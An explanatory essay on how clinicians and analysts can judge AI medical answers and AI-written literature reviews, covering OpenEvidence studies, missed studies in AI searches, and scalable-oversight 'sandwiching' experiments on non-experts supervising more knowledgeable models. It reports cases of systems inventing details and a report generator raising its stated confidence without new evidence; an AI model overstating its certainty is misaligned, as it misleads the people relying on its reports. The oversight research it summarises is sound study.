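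OpenEvidence's EvidenceGrade feature, which the company launched in July 2026, grades the quality of the published evidence behind every answer, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence*. Pennic (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence Launches EvidenceGrade to Bring Real-Time Source Quality Grading to Clinical AI* that the feature uses GRADE, a framework that guideline panels use to rate how certain a conclusion is. Under GRADE, randomised trials start with a high rating and observational studies with a low one. Raters then lower the rating if, for instance, the studies are biased, disagree with each other, or involve patients unlike the ones in question.

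A grade could keep a physician from giving a study of 40 patients as much weight as a large trial. But GRADE is meant for a whole body of evidence, and software can grade only the studies it has found. The physician also has to trust the AI's grading, or read the studies to check it.

The references help a physician least in detecting the remaining fault, an incomplete set of sources. Lotan's figures average about 33 citations per answer. If 200 studies compare drugs A and B, an answer with 33 citations can cite only about a sixth of them. Some of the 33 may be reviews that cover many of the rest, but the physician doesn't know how the software chose among the studies.

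OpenEvidence's *Why Was This Source Cited?* partly explains the tool's choice of references by describing labels that mark them as highly relevant, from top journals or new. Lotan and colleagues also found that most references were recent and came from high-impact journals. These preferences are sensible for a doctor who wants current, well-reviewed research, but they could distort a summary of the whole literature. A trial that finds no difference between two drugs is less exciting than one that finds a large difference, so it may appear in a less prominent journal. A tool that favours prominent journals would then tend to overstate the difference between the drugs.

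A physician can partly test for omissions by asking the reverse question, such as which studies found drug B better for elderly patients. If the tool produces eight good trials that were absent from its first answer, that answer was incomplete. The physician learns less if it produces none, because the second search covers the same collection and may miss the same studies.

### How often the answers are right

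The systematic review found only 11 studies of OpenEvidence, many of them small or confined to narrow fields. The tool did best on structured questions that guidelines cover, but its accuracy varied on complex cases, so checking its answers matters. It also often reinforced physicians' decisions instead of changing them, which may discourage a physician from reconsidering a wrong decision.

In *Promise or Precaution*, eleven clinicians in six countries searched for ten common conditions and rated the results themselves. They judged about 88% of the searches completely or almost entirely accurate, but the figure for comprehensiveness was only 73%. Even when an answer is accurate, a physician unfamiliar with the condition would miss omissions that clinicians who treat it can notice.

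Boing Boing, citing NBC News, reports an unpublished study from December 2025 in which OpenEvidence answered fewer than 45 in 100 difficult medical questions correctly, despite a perfect score on the US medical licensing examination. A physician can be much less selective about which answers to override and still improve on an AI that is right 45% of the time than on one that is right 90% of the time. How far to defer therefore depends on the kind of question.

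Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, told Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*, that he uses OpenEvidence for simple look-ups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. This rule does not require him to judge each answer, but it is hard to apply to questions about a whole research literature. "Which drug is better for elderly patients?" is as short as a question about a dose, yet answering it may take as much judgement as a difficult case.

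Exam scores no longer help much in choosing a tool. In OpenEvidence's own tests, reported by TechTarget, its new model, Darwin, answered all 660 licensing-style questions correctly, and Claude Fable 5 missed two (99.7%). Darwin is also a research preview open only to selected institutions and researchers, so its score is not evidence about the answers most physicians receive.

### Two comparisons with opposite winners

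In June 2026 two groups compared OpenEvidence with general-purpose AI models and reached opposite conclusions. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, published their comparison in *Nature Medicine*. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports that OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on licensing-style questions, against 97.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 62.6% on HealthBench, a set of realistic health conversations, against 77.0% to 88.0% for the three general models. The general models also did better on 100 questions that physicians had asked in practice. Twelve physicians graded the answers without knowing which system had written each one.

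OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and a public apology. It objected, among other things, that the general models had probably been trained on the test questions and their answers. According to Spichak, the journal's reviewers had raised a similar problem, and Oermann's team added the 100 real questions in response. The objection is reasonable for the two public tests but much weaker for the real questions. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, found the real questions its most compelling part, though she thought general models would benefit there from being more fluent and conversational.

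The company also alleged a conflict of interest, saying that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product and that the paper appeared after the company refused. Oermann replied that the team had disclosed its interests under the journal's rules and stood by the results. A rival product would be a good reason to scrutinize how the team chose its questions and scoring rules. It is less likely to have affected the grades, because the graders did not know whose answers they were reading.

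The other comparison is *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026). None of the authors is affiliated with OpenEvidence, but the company supplied the questions, emailed the survey to physicians and paid those who took part. It contacted 12,000 physicians, of whom 149 completed the survey. They saw two answers side by side, without the systems' names, and chose the better one on five measures. On accuracy, they preferred OpenEvidence's answer in roughly 41% of the comparisons that included it, preferred the other system's in about 17%, and rated the two about equal in the rest.

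| | NYU Langone study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Where physicians had asked the questions | The hospital's ChatGPT system | OpenEvidence |
| Real questions | 100 | 620 |
| Physicians who graded | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states |
| Method | Scored each answer separately | Compared two answers |
| Higher ratings | General models | OpenEvidence |

Each study used questions that physicians had originally asked one kind of system, and that kind of system won. Feng and colleagues suggest that physicians may use the two kinds for different purposes. If so, both results could be right, and each would be most useful to a physician for judging questions like the ones in that study. Feng's team also found an advantage for OpenEvidence, though a smaller one, on HealthBench questions, which had not come from its users.

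Physicians' preference for an answer also doesn't show that it is accurate, because the better of two answers may still be wrong. The physicians took a median of 127 seconds to compare two answers on all five measures, so few can have looked anything up. Neither study provides a lasting track record, because OpenEvidence changes continually. It had no version number for Feng's team to record, so a physician cannot tell whether they are using the version the researchers tested.

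### Clinicians who distrust AI and use it

Epocrates, which makes a medical reference app, surveyed 519 clinicians (*Survey*, 2026). About 70% used AI at work, and 82% called lack of trust a problem. The figure was 89% among users, which implies about two thirds among the others. Distrust therefore did not keep the users from using AI. The gap may exist because people notice more errors once they use AI, or because users care more about the subject.

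The survey covered every kind of AI, including software that writes up consultations, so the distrust may not be about tools like OpenEvidence. But 54% of the AI users had used it for research or literature review. epocrates notes that physicians can check a narrow answer about one guideline fairly easily, but that a summary of a large body of evidence is much harder to verify, especially in an unfamiliar area.

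Physicians often ask OpenEvidence questions outside their own field. In the JAMA study, these made up between 35% and 88% of questions, depending on the specialty. Emergency medicine had the highest share, but that figure probably overstates the problem, since emergency physicians deal with heart attacks every week without being cardiologists. Still, a physician asking outside their field is less likely to have an answer of their own to compare with the AI's.

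Physicians who say they distrust AI do not necessarily check its answers. An October 2026 news report, *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds*, describes a randomised study in which internal medicine specialists adopted recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they believed a human or an AI had written them. How often physicians open the sources behind an answer would be more telling. Neither the epocrates survey nor *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, Harvard Medical School's account of the JAMA study that the university led, reports this figure, though OpenEvidence could presumably measure it by counting clicks on its citations.

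Physicians are unlikely to open most of the references. At three minutes each, reading 33 would take more than an hour and a half, which is too long for a question that came up between two patients. A physician with a few minutes to spare should probably open the source for the sentence they intend to act on. When the answer depends on all the references, random sampling methods can help decide how many to check.

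### What a reference is worth, opened or unopened

Opening even one reference can give a physician some evidence about whether a particular answer is right. Suppose they are 85% confident in an answer and open the source for its main claim. Suppose also that the source has a 95% chance of supporting the claim if the answer is right, and a 60% chance if it is wrong, because a wrong answer can be based on an accurate report of a real but unrepresentative paper. The physician's confidence should then rise to only 90% if the source supports the claim, and fall to 41% if it doesn't.

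On these figures, about one check in ten would fail, and checking is mostly useful in those cases. The figures are invented, but they fit Chanda and colleagues' finding that physicians who had the right answer nearly always kept it when the AI gave a wrong one and they saw no support for it in the sources.

A reference the physician has not opened is much weaker evidence. OpenEvidence attaches references to its wrong answers as well as its right ones, so their presence does not help a physician tell the two apart. A famous journal's name has the same limitation, because its editors and reviewers assessed the paper but never saw the AI's sentence about it. *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model* uses the term "citation veneer" for an answer that looks well sourced but is wrong or poorly supported.

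Feng's study suggests that physicians easily form an impression of good sourcing. Two thirds of the graders, chosen at random, saw the answers without citations, and the main analysis used their ratings. They were still asked which answer had more authoritative sources, and OpenEvidence had its largest advantage on this question, with wins exceeding losses by 39 percentage points. The text of an answer may mention a guideline or a trial, so the graders could have judged by that, but they could not have known whether the sources supported the text. When asked which answer was easier to verify, pairs of graders agreed little more than they would have by chance.

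References that a physician never opens can still justify some trust if other people open them. If physicians had opened one reference in 1% of the 18 million consultations in December 2025, they would have made 180,000 checks that month. If one in 200 of those references had failed to support its sentence, the checks would have exposed about 900 errors. A physician who reads none of the sources would then rely on colleagues who do, much as Hardwig's layperson relies on experts who have the evidence.

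This works only if the colleagues report the errors they find and the company corrects them. Other physicians also need to know how many errors the colleagues found, or they cannot tell a tool with few errors from one whose errors nobody reports.

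## Researchers and policy analysts using AI-written literature reviews

Researchers and policy analysts may ask an AI to review everything that studies have found on a question. The most careful kind of review is the systematic review, in which the reviewers fix their search terms and selection rules in advance and report how many papers they rejected and why. It often takes more than a thousand hours of work, so an AI that needs minutes is appealing. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* reports a test on dental implants in which ChatGPT found 11 of the 23 relevant articles in 19 minutes. The search and selection took two human reviewers 13 and 15 hours.

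### What each step can lose

To write a review, an AI has to search for papers, select the relevant ones, extract their results and combine them. A study lost at any step is missing from all later steps, and the finished text reads just as smoothly without it.

Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSynthesis*, describe a system that carries out every step of a review. They asked it whether messages written by language models persuade people better than messages written by humans, and compared its output with a 2025 meta-analysis (a review that averages the results of its studies) by Hölbling and colleagues. AutoSynthesis found 28 papers, kept 25 after reading their titles and abstracts, and judged 19 eligible after reading the full texts. It averaged results from only 8 because it could not get usable numbers from the other 11. The system prints these counts in a diagram, but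 someone who reads only the conclusion will not know that most of the eligible papers were left out of the average.

AutoSynthesis missed two of the seven studies that the human reviewers had used. Its search did not find one, and it could not download the other. The human reviewers had also missed at least one relevant study, a preprint on a website they had not searched. AutoSynthesis included that preprint, a newer study, and a third study that measured which messages people preferred rather than which ones persuaded them. The human review's lead author judged this last study irrelevant.

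The two averages were 0.143 standard deviations for AutoSynthesis and 0.020 for the human review, with positive numbers favouring the language models. Taherinezhad and colleagues call the conclusions broadly similar because the gap is smaller than 0.20, a margin that earlier researchers had used. That margin is too generous here, because it would have counted any AutoSynthesis result between −0.18 and 0.22 as agreement, including one in which humans were clearly more persuasive. A policy analyst would learn from AutoSynthesis that language models are slightly more persuasive than people, and from the human review that there is hardly any difference. Missing studies may not explain the whole gap, since the two reviews also calculated somewhat different effects from studies they shared.

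### Why a missing study is hard to notice

Checking the references does not reveal a missing study. To notice the gap, the reader must already know the study or repeat the search.

Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, compared Elicit, a commercial research tool, with the searches behind four existing reviews. In February and March 2025, they gave Elicit each review's question. Elicit took the 500 papers it ranked most relevant to the question and screened them against the review's criteria. Lau and Golder then counted the eligible papers that Elicit or the original reviewers had found.

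| Review | Eligible papers | Elicit never retrieved | Elicit retrieved but rejected | Original reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms of vaping | 58 | 31 | 11 | 2 |
| Cost-effectiveness of physical activity schemes | 51 | 27 | 11 | 1 |
| Fertility treatment | 52 | 12 | 4 | 4 |
| Breast reconstruction | 45 | 21 | 8 | 4 |
| Total | 206 | 91 | 34 | 11 |

Elicit missed 125 of the 206 papers, and the original reviewers missed 11. Elicit provides a spreadsheet showing how each paper fared on each criterion, so a user could have recovered the 34 papers that Elicit rejected. One paper on breast reconstruction met every criterion but scored 4.8, and Elicit accepted only scores above 4.8. The other 91 papers never reached the spreadsheet, so a user who checked every row would not have found them. At least 76 of them were in the database that Elicit searches, so Elicit had presumably ranked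 them below the top 500.

Newer systems also leave out many studies. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave three web-searching chatbots questions from 20 new reviews by Cochrane, a respected publisher of systematic reviews in medicine. They asked each chatbot every question four times as a patient, four times as a clinician and four times as a researcher, for a total of 720 answers. On average, an answer cited 39.2% of the studies that the Cochrane reviewers had included. GPT-5.5 cited 63.1%, Claude Sonnet 5 cited 37.0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro cited 17.3%. These were ordinary chats, and the companies' slower research modes might have done better. Claiming to be a researcher instead of a patient raised the share by 6.8 percentage points, so two people can get different evidence on the same question without knowing it.

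The chatbots were also more likely to find large trials. The odds that at least one answer cited a trial rose 50% with each doubling of the trial's size. Large trials are usually more reliable, so missing some small ones may barely change an average. Missing them matters more if they are the only trials that studied the people the analyst cares about, such as patients over 85.

An analyst might try to estimate how much is missing by running two searches and comparing them. Ecologists count the fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking one catch and seeing how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one search finds a studies, another finds b, and c of these are the same, then

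estimated total = a × b / c

The formula assumes that finding a study in one search makes it no more likely to turn up in the other. That was false in Liu's results, where GPT-5.5 and Claude tended to miss the same studies. Across all their answers, GPT-5.5 cited 303 of the Cochrane studies and Claude cited 236, with 212 in common. The formula gives an estimated total of 303 × 236 / 212, or about 337, but the reviews included 442, so the two searches looked more complete than they were. Adding Gemini's answers brings the number found to 328, and 114 studies appeared in none of the 720 answers. Goldman's warning about advisers who echo each other therefore applies to what AIs leave out as well as to what they assert.

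Human reviews are an imperfect standard too. *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026) compares nine sets of human and AI decisions about the same records. Only 84 of the 316 eligible records were kept in all nine sets. Seven were kept in just one set, and in each case people had made that decision. But the reviewers could confirm that a record was eligible only if a person or an AI had first passed it on for a closer look. The 316 therefore exclude any eligible records that every person and AI rejected, and nobody knows how many of those there are.

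### When the AI misses less than people do

AI can be better than people at screening, the step in which reviewers decide which papers from their search are eligible. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* reports that a system called otto-SR correctly kept 96.7% of eligible papers, compared with 81.7% for graduate-level researchers, and wrongly kept about as few ineligible ones. When the team used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with the original reviewers' 64. Some of the extra studies may have been newer than the original reviews. After people had checked the disputed decisions, two reviews gained a statistically significant result from the added data and one lost it.

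This does not contradict Lau and Golder, because otto-SR screened papers that a search had already gathered, and most of the papers Elicit missed were lost before screening. An analyst should therefore ask where the AI searched before asking how well it selected, since screening cannot recover papers that the search missed.

Checking the rejected papers by hand soon becomes a lot of work. In *AI-Assisted Systematic Review*, GPT-5 Thinking ranked 144,120 abstracts for 25 reviews. The top 15% contained 79% of the main publications that the human reviewers had included, but finding all of them would have meant reading 89% of the abstracts. Reading a little further down the list finds some of the missing studies but gives little assurance about the rest.

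A team can also have another AI recheck the rejected papers. For *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a November 2026 review of AI analysis of heart scans, an AI agent read the titles of 1,415 records and selected 135. Another agent session reviewed the 1,280 rejected records and flagged 125 for a second look. A third session then assessed those 125 and a random 50 of the others without seeing the earlier verdicts. The recheck flagged almost as many records as the agent had originally selected, so either the selection was too strict or the recheck was too lenient. Either way, a reader who knows about the recheck has a better reason to trust the selection than one who sees only a list of references. The recheck could not recover papers that the search had never returned, and AI sessions may share blind spots, as the chatbots in Liu's study did.

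### What users say they trust

Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026), in *Usable Is Not Enough*, studied trust in CoSLR, a system that drafts each part of a systematic review and waits for the user's approval at key points. After using it for about 15 minutes, 63 people, mostly students and researchers in software engineering, rated how far they would trust its summaries and reports without additional human checking. The average was 3.02 out of 5; 19 people chose 1 or 2, 22 chose 3, and 22 chose 4 or 5.

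Among participants who called themselves researchers, 30.0% gave a rating of 4 or 5, compared with 43.5% of the others. The difference could easily be chance, but the study was too small to reliably detect anything but a large difference, so it doesn't rule out an effect of research experience. Islam and colleagues also did not measure the accuracy of CoSLR's output, so it is unclear whether 3.02 was too much trust or too little. They do note as a weakness that a user can complete each approval step with a single confirmation. A person who trusts the draft can therefore approve it without reading it, and the record will still show that a human signed it off.

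In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, Gautam, Choi and colleagues (2026) watched 15 researchers, most of them doctoral students, think aloud as they explored a literature with AI tools. One participant, a neuroscientist, said of an irrelevant reference, "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." She could recognise the problem because she knew the field. Another participant worried that students would not know whether information applied to their question.

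All 15 participants relied on signs such as a familiar author, a well-known journal or a high citation count to decide which papers to take seriously. These signs help in judging the papers on a list but are less useful for noticing missing ones, and one participant complained that he could not see how a tool had chosen its papers. A researcher could use her knowledge of the field to list ten studies that any good review should include, then count how many the AI found. But she is likely to think of large, famous studies, which chatbots find more easily, so the result would overstate how complete the review is.

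Ten of the 15 said they kept AI for low-stakes work, such as getting an overview of a literature or finding a research gap. An overview is a reasonable use if the researcher then reads the papers herself. Finding a gap is riskier, because it means concluding that nobody has studied something, and an AI that misses half the studies will report gaps that do not exist. A doctoral student who believes the AI could spend a year repeating someone else's work.

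### Trust in the World Bank's reports

AVA is an AI tool for policy and development work that answers only from a library of more than 4,000 World Bank reports. In *Learning from AVA*, Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues (2026) followed more than 2,200 people who signed up for the tool in 116 countries, and interviewed 20 of them. Four of the six authors work at the World Bank.

The interviewees said they trusted AVA mainly because they respected the World Bank, they could click a citation to see the relevant passage on its page, and AVA responded "I don't know" when it lacked evidence. Seventeen of the 20 gave the citations the highest rating for usefulness, but most did not check every one. They typically opened a citation when a claim was surprising or contained a number. This is a sensible way to look for misquoted sources, but it will seldom reveal a missing study, because a one-sided summary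 may contain no surprising claim to check.

AVA's refusals are useful evidence that it does not try to answer every question. Before answering, it checks what share of its claims the documents support and whether different sources agree. AVA declined 40% to 70% of questions when its library held about 50 reports, and fewer than 10% after the library grew to over 4,000. But it makes these checks only against the library. Suppose three World Bank reports in the library praise a school meals programme, while six studies outside it found that the programme had no effect. An answer based on the three reports could pass both checks, so AVA would not decline the question.

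The Bank's reputation is a reason to trust the quality of its reports, but not their completeness. One interviewee, a policy analyst, treated the two as the same. Because she knew who had produced the material, she said, "I don't have to think that I haven't done enough research." The Bank also finances many of the programmes its reports assess, and Goldman would want a novice to consider that kind of interest. AVA's narrow library does have one advantage over a general chatbot. Its users know what it excludes, so an analyst can decide to look for university studies separately.

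### Stated trust and actual reliance

In AVA's final survey, 82% of the 118 users who answered called its insights accurate and trustworthy. In usage logs covering a wider group, 73% of users never returned for a second session. People who liked the tool were probably more likely to answer the survey, and some of those who left may have got what they needed. Neither figure measures how often users accepted a wrong or incomplete answer.

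The interviewees' account of when they opened citations comes closer to describing reliance, but it is self-reported. Gautam and colleagues observed people at work, and eight of the 15 checked references or abstracts by hand, often more than once. People may check more when they know a researcher is watching.

None of these studies can be compared with the full-deference baseline, because none recorded both whether the AI was right and whether the user accepted its answer. An experiment could record both by adapting the trials in which physicians received planted errors. Researchers would take a good review, remove studies whose absence changes its conclusion, and give analysts either the full or the reduced version. They would then record who accepted the conclusion, who rejected it, and who searched for more studies. Searching matters most when studies are missing, because analysts who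 rejected the conclusion without searching would only be guessing.

### Whether the AI's confidence can guide the reader

An AI that reliably declined questions it could not answer correctly would solve part of the problem. Suppose two models each answer 60 of 100 factual questions correctly. One answers 20 of the remaining questions wrongly and declines 20, so 75% of its answers are right. The other answers only two wrongly and declines 38, so 97% of its answers are right. Choosing a model that declines more often is therefore an easy way to get more trustworthy answers, at least on questions about single facts. A literature review is different because a model can correctly report every paper it found and have no sign that it missed others.

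Yuan, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation*, built a system that attaches a confidence score to individual claims in a research report. They treat scores above 6 as high and below 4 as low. The score is meant to reflect how well the evidence the system has gathered supports a claim, but a reader could easily mistake it for the probability that the claim is true.

In one worked example, an AI system's confidence scores did not match its evidence. The system was researching the investor Duan Yongping when a search returned a one-line summary of his three principles, and it gave a confidence of 3. It then opened the page, found only the same line, and raised its confidence to 8. The principles may well be correct, but the system had no new evidence for them. In the finished report, a passage on Warren Buffett's well-documented investment in Coca-Cola scored only 3.

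Yuan and colleagues tested the confidence scores on questions with checkable answers, because a long report has no answer key. The scores are well calibrated if claims given 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Their system's calibration error was 0.34, slightly better than Claude 4 Sonnet's 0.36. They also say their method significantly increases users' trust, but their experiments did not include users. Even if it does, more trust is an improvement only if readers trust the right claims more than the wrong ones. It is reasonable to open a source because a claim scored low, but the scores are not yet a good reason to skip one.

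An analyst can also be confident in each claim without knowing whether the AI has emphasised the right ones. A review might cite every relevant study but give a paragraph to a minor result and half a sentence to the trial that should settle the question. If an older human-written review exists, the analyst can look up which studies it treated as decisive and check whether the AI omitted or barely mentioned any of them.

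## Sandwiching: non-experts questioning a model that knows more

Someone who accepts an AI's account of a literature may never find out whether it was right. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving people questions that they cannot answer on their own but that somebody else can, then comparing the answers. This design, called sandwiching, comes from work on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

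### Cotra's medical example

Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, using the example of a language model that gives medical advice. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) explains that a model such as GPT-3 has memorised far more medical research than any one clinician, but also outdated and debunked research and what untrained people write about medicine on social media. Its advice may draw on any of these. In Cotra's example, a group of non-clinicians has to get the model to give only sound advice. They may question or retrain it, but may not ask a clinician or consult the medical literature. Clinicians judge the result at the end.

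The group might begin by asking the same question in many ways, and accept an answer only if the model keeps giving it with consistent, plausible reasons. This should filter out answers that the model makes up anew each time. It would be less likely to catch a discredited treatment that thousands of web pages recommend, because the model might recommend it every time.

Sandwiching is named for the model's position between non-experts and experts. The non-experts understand the task and try to do it well, but lack some of the knowledge it requires. The model has most of that knowledge but does not reliably use it as the non-experts want. The experts can do the task themselves, and their judgement is the standard for judging everyone else's.

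A full research programme would run as two nested loops. In the inner loop, non-experts try a method, look at the model's answers and adjust the method until they are convinced that the answers are good. The experts then check the answers. In the outer loop, the researchers use the experts' verdict to improve the method and run the inner loop again. They finish when they can say whether any method of that type works, how often it fails and how much harm its failures would do.

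Sandwiching aims to find a method that non-experts can use correctly on the first attempt, with no experts to check them. A physician who asks an AI about 200 studies they have not read is already in that position, because they question the AI until they are satisfied and then prescribe.

### The first test

Bowman and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, ran the first experiment of this kind. To simplify the design, they let participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and they used an existing answer key in place of the experts. The model was a chat assistant, weak by today's standards.

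Participants answered four-option multiple-choice questions from two sources, MMLU and QuALITY. MMLU is a collection of exam questions that range from school to professional level. QuALITY tests understanding of stories about 5,000 words long, and participants had five minutes for each of its questions.

Five people worked on each set. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it, and rated their confidence each time. They could reset the conversation, which wiped the model's memory of it, and ask again to see whether the answer changed.

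| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model, asked directly | 57% | 59% |
| Model, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| People alone, answers pooled | 66% | 50% |
| People with the model, answers pooled | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model beat the model's own best score by about 10 percentage points on both the exam questions and the story questions. They also beat people working alone, by 18 points on the exam questions and 28 on the story questions. Bowman and colleagues report a gain of up to 36 points, which comes from pooling the four participants' answers to the story questions.

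These participants scored much higher than the 57% to 59% they would have got by pasting in each question and copying the model's answer. Few of the doctors in the experiments with wrong advice did better than they would have by always following it.

These results leave out one participant from each set. Without the model, one answered 84% of the exam questions correctly and the other 89% of the story questions. Both beat the model's best score, so neither could represent someone who knows less than the model. Bowman and colleagues could not fully rule out cheating, but thought the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading.

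The exclusion is reasonable given the purpose of the design, but it removes the people the model was least likely to help. Someone who is right 84% of the time has little reason to defer to a model that is right 57% of the time. A hospital or ministry will employ some people like that, and it cannot assume they would gain as much as the other eight did.

The participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which is help that a physician does not get. Bowman and colleagues did this so that people could learn which ways of questioning the model worked. Accuracy rose by only 0.7 points on average between the first and second halves of the assisted questions, so the participants probably learned little from the feedback after the early questions. But they would have learned quickly from it how far to trust the model.

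Pooling made the group overconfident. On 84 of the 100 exam questions, the participants' combined confidence reached the 99% cap, but only 81% of those answers were right. The pooling method multiplies people's probabilities as if each person had reached an answer independently. If four people are each 80% confident in the same answer, the method makes the group more than 99.9% confident before the cap applies. But the participants had all consulted the same model, and if it had misled one of them, it had probably misled others. Four colleagues who each ask the same AI about drug A and then compare answers have the same problem.

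### Five minutes with an unread story

The story questions resemble the physician's problem more closely than the exam questions do. Anyone with enough time could read the text, but a story of that length takes 15 to 30 minutes. The model had the whole story in its context, so participants had to rely on the model to find what mattered.

Participants could check some of what the model told them. One participant's most reliable method was to ask a question and then ask for a quotation that contained the answer. When the model paraphrased instead, it often mentioned a specific detail, such as a radium gun, that participants could search for in the story. A physician does much the same when they open the reference cited for the one sentence they intend to act on.

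But the story questions are easier to check than a claim about a literature. Five minutes is at least a sixth of the time needed to read the story, but only 1/1,200 of the 100 hours needed to read 200 papers. The model also had the complete story, whereas an AI that searches for studies may miss some. And a single passage can settle whether a character was engaged to be married, but working out which drug the research favours takes more than one paper.

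Participants found the model less helpful on questions that were open to interpretation, such as what a story's message was. On these questions, it tended to invent things or read too much into weak hints in the text. Deciding what 200 conflicting studies show is more like interpreting a story than finding a quotation in it.

### Answering when they knew and deferring when they did not

Bowman's participants thought careful questioning had helped them. They asked for facts and definitions before asking for an answer, tested each option separately as true or false, and learned to distrust the model's arithmetic and long chains of reasoning. Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and found signs of a simpler explanation.

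On the exam questions, participants sent the model an average of 4.5 messages when they got the answer right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. Accuracy was highest when they sent none. In a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model, the gap was wider, with averages of 3.6 and 5.8. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants answered a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model.

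The message counts are weak evidence by themselves. People ask more about hard questions, and they get more hard questions wrong however well they ask. But some arithmetic shows that the simple strategy could have produced the whole result. Let k be the share of exam questions to which a person knows the answer, and assume that they guess among the four options on the rest. Their accuracy without the model was 57%, so

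k + (1 − k)/4 = 0.57

which makes k about 0.43. If they answer those questions themselves and copy the model on the others, and the model is right 57% of the time there too, their accuracy is 0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57, or between 75% and 76%. People with the model actually scored 75.4%. They may still have questioned it skilfully, but they did not need to spot a single flaw in its reasoning to do as well as they did.

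The strategy is a sensible one for as long as the person knows things that the model does not. If m is the model's accuracy on the questions that the person can answer, then

gain over full deference = k(1 − m)

With k at 0.43 and m at 0.57, the gain is 18 points. If the model is right on 95% of the questions people know the answers to, the gain falls to 2 points, and if it is right on all of them there is no gain. Even the 2-point gain depends on people never being wrong about what they think they know. If 5% of the answers they feel sure of are wrong, they gain nothing by overriding a model that is right on 95% of those questions, and they do worse by overriding a more accurate one.

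A physician who asks about a literature they have not read starts with k close to zero, so the strategy is barely better for them than full deference.

The explanation does not fit the story questions, since nobody could know the answers before opening the story. Recchia and colleagues found no link between the number of messages and accuracy on these questions. The participants' success on them probably came more from checking the model's answers against the text.

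### Questioning the model about law, medicine and Lojban

Recchia and colleagues next ran an experiment with questions that few participants could answer in advance. They recruited 192 people online and gave each four questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Every question had two possible answers. Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, typically spending about seven minutes on each question. They could not look anything up.

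Each participant had four questions, three of which the model had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right. They also received advice, drawn from Bowman's experiment, on how to question it.

Participants' accuracy rose from 55%, little better than guessing, to 71% after they questioned the model. Recchia and colleagues had predicted that participants would be more accurate than the model, which was right 75% of the time, but participants would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

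The published counts make it possible to estimate how people fell short. Each of the 192 participants faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them (about 38%) answered it correctly. For overall accuracy to be 71%, participants must also have rejected about 18% of the model's right answers. To do better than a model that is right three times in four, people have to correct its wrong answers at more than three times the rate at which they reject its right ones. These participants did so at only about twice the rate.

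Good questioning accounted for only 40 of the 72 successes, or about one in five of the wrong answers. In these cases, participants caught GPT-3.5 contradicting itself, worked out the answer from its responses, or both. In another 20, the model simply switched to the right answer during the conversation. In the remaining 12, the participant had made a slip, broken the rules, known the answer already or learned nothing useful. Looking for contradictions works when a model's mistakes are inconsistent, but a model that has learned a mistaken consensus may give the same wrong answer however often someone resets the conversation.

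Half of the participants also read two arguments by GPT-3.5, one for each answer, before they started asking questions. This made them less inclined to follow the model. The average shift would have taken someone who started undecided to 74% confidence in the model's answer, compared with 83% without the arguments. Participants who read the arguments did better when the model was wrong and not clearly worse when it was right.

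Their overall accuracy was 73%, no better than if they had accepted every answer the model gave. The others scored 69%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance in an experiment this small. If the gap was real and came entirely from the questions that the model had got wrong, the arguments helped people correct about 16 more of every 100 wrong answers, which would be a useful effect.

Reading both arguments also made people's confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Recchia and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between the probability someone gives and the truth, so lower scores are better. The average was 0.376 for people who saw both arguments and 0.329 for those who did not. The arguments made people less sure of the model's answers, most of which were right. With a less accurate model, the same caution might have improved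 their scores.

### Research that raised confidence in wrong answers

It is hard to catch an error in seven minutes with a chatbot and no other source. In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and access to the internet. They hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom who had done well on a short version of the task, and paid each at least $840 to answer 48 questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, and each again had two options.

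For each question, participants rated how likely each option was to be correct. They then read GPT-4's answer and reasoning and rated the options again. After about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools, they gave their final probabilities. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and participants again knew that it was right most of the time. Half of them also received six questions written by GPT-4 to guide their research into its answer.

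Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer.

| Participants | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First study, before questioning the model | 55% |
| First study, after questioning it | 69% |
| First study, after also reading both arguments | 73% |
| Second study, research only | 73% |
| Second study, AI's answer and research | 74% |
| Second study, AI's answer, research and guiding questions | 73% |
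| Always accepting the AI's answer, either study | 75% |

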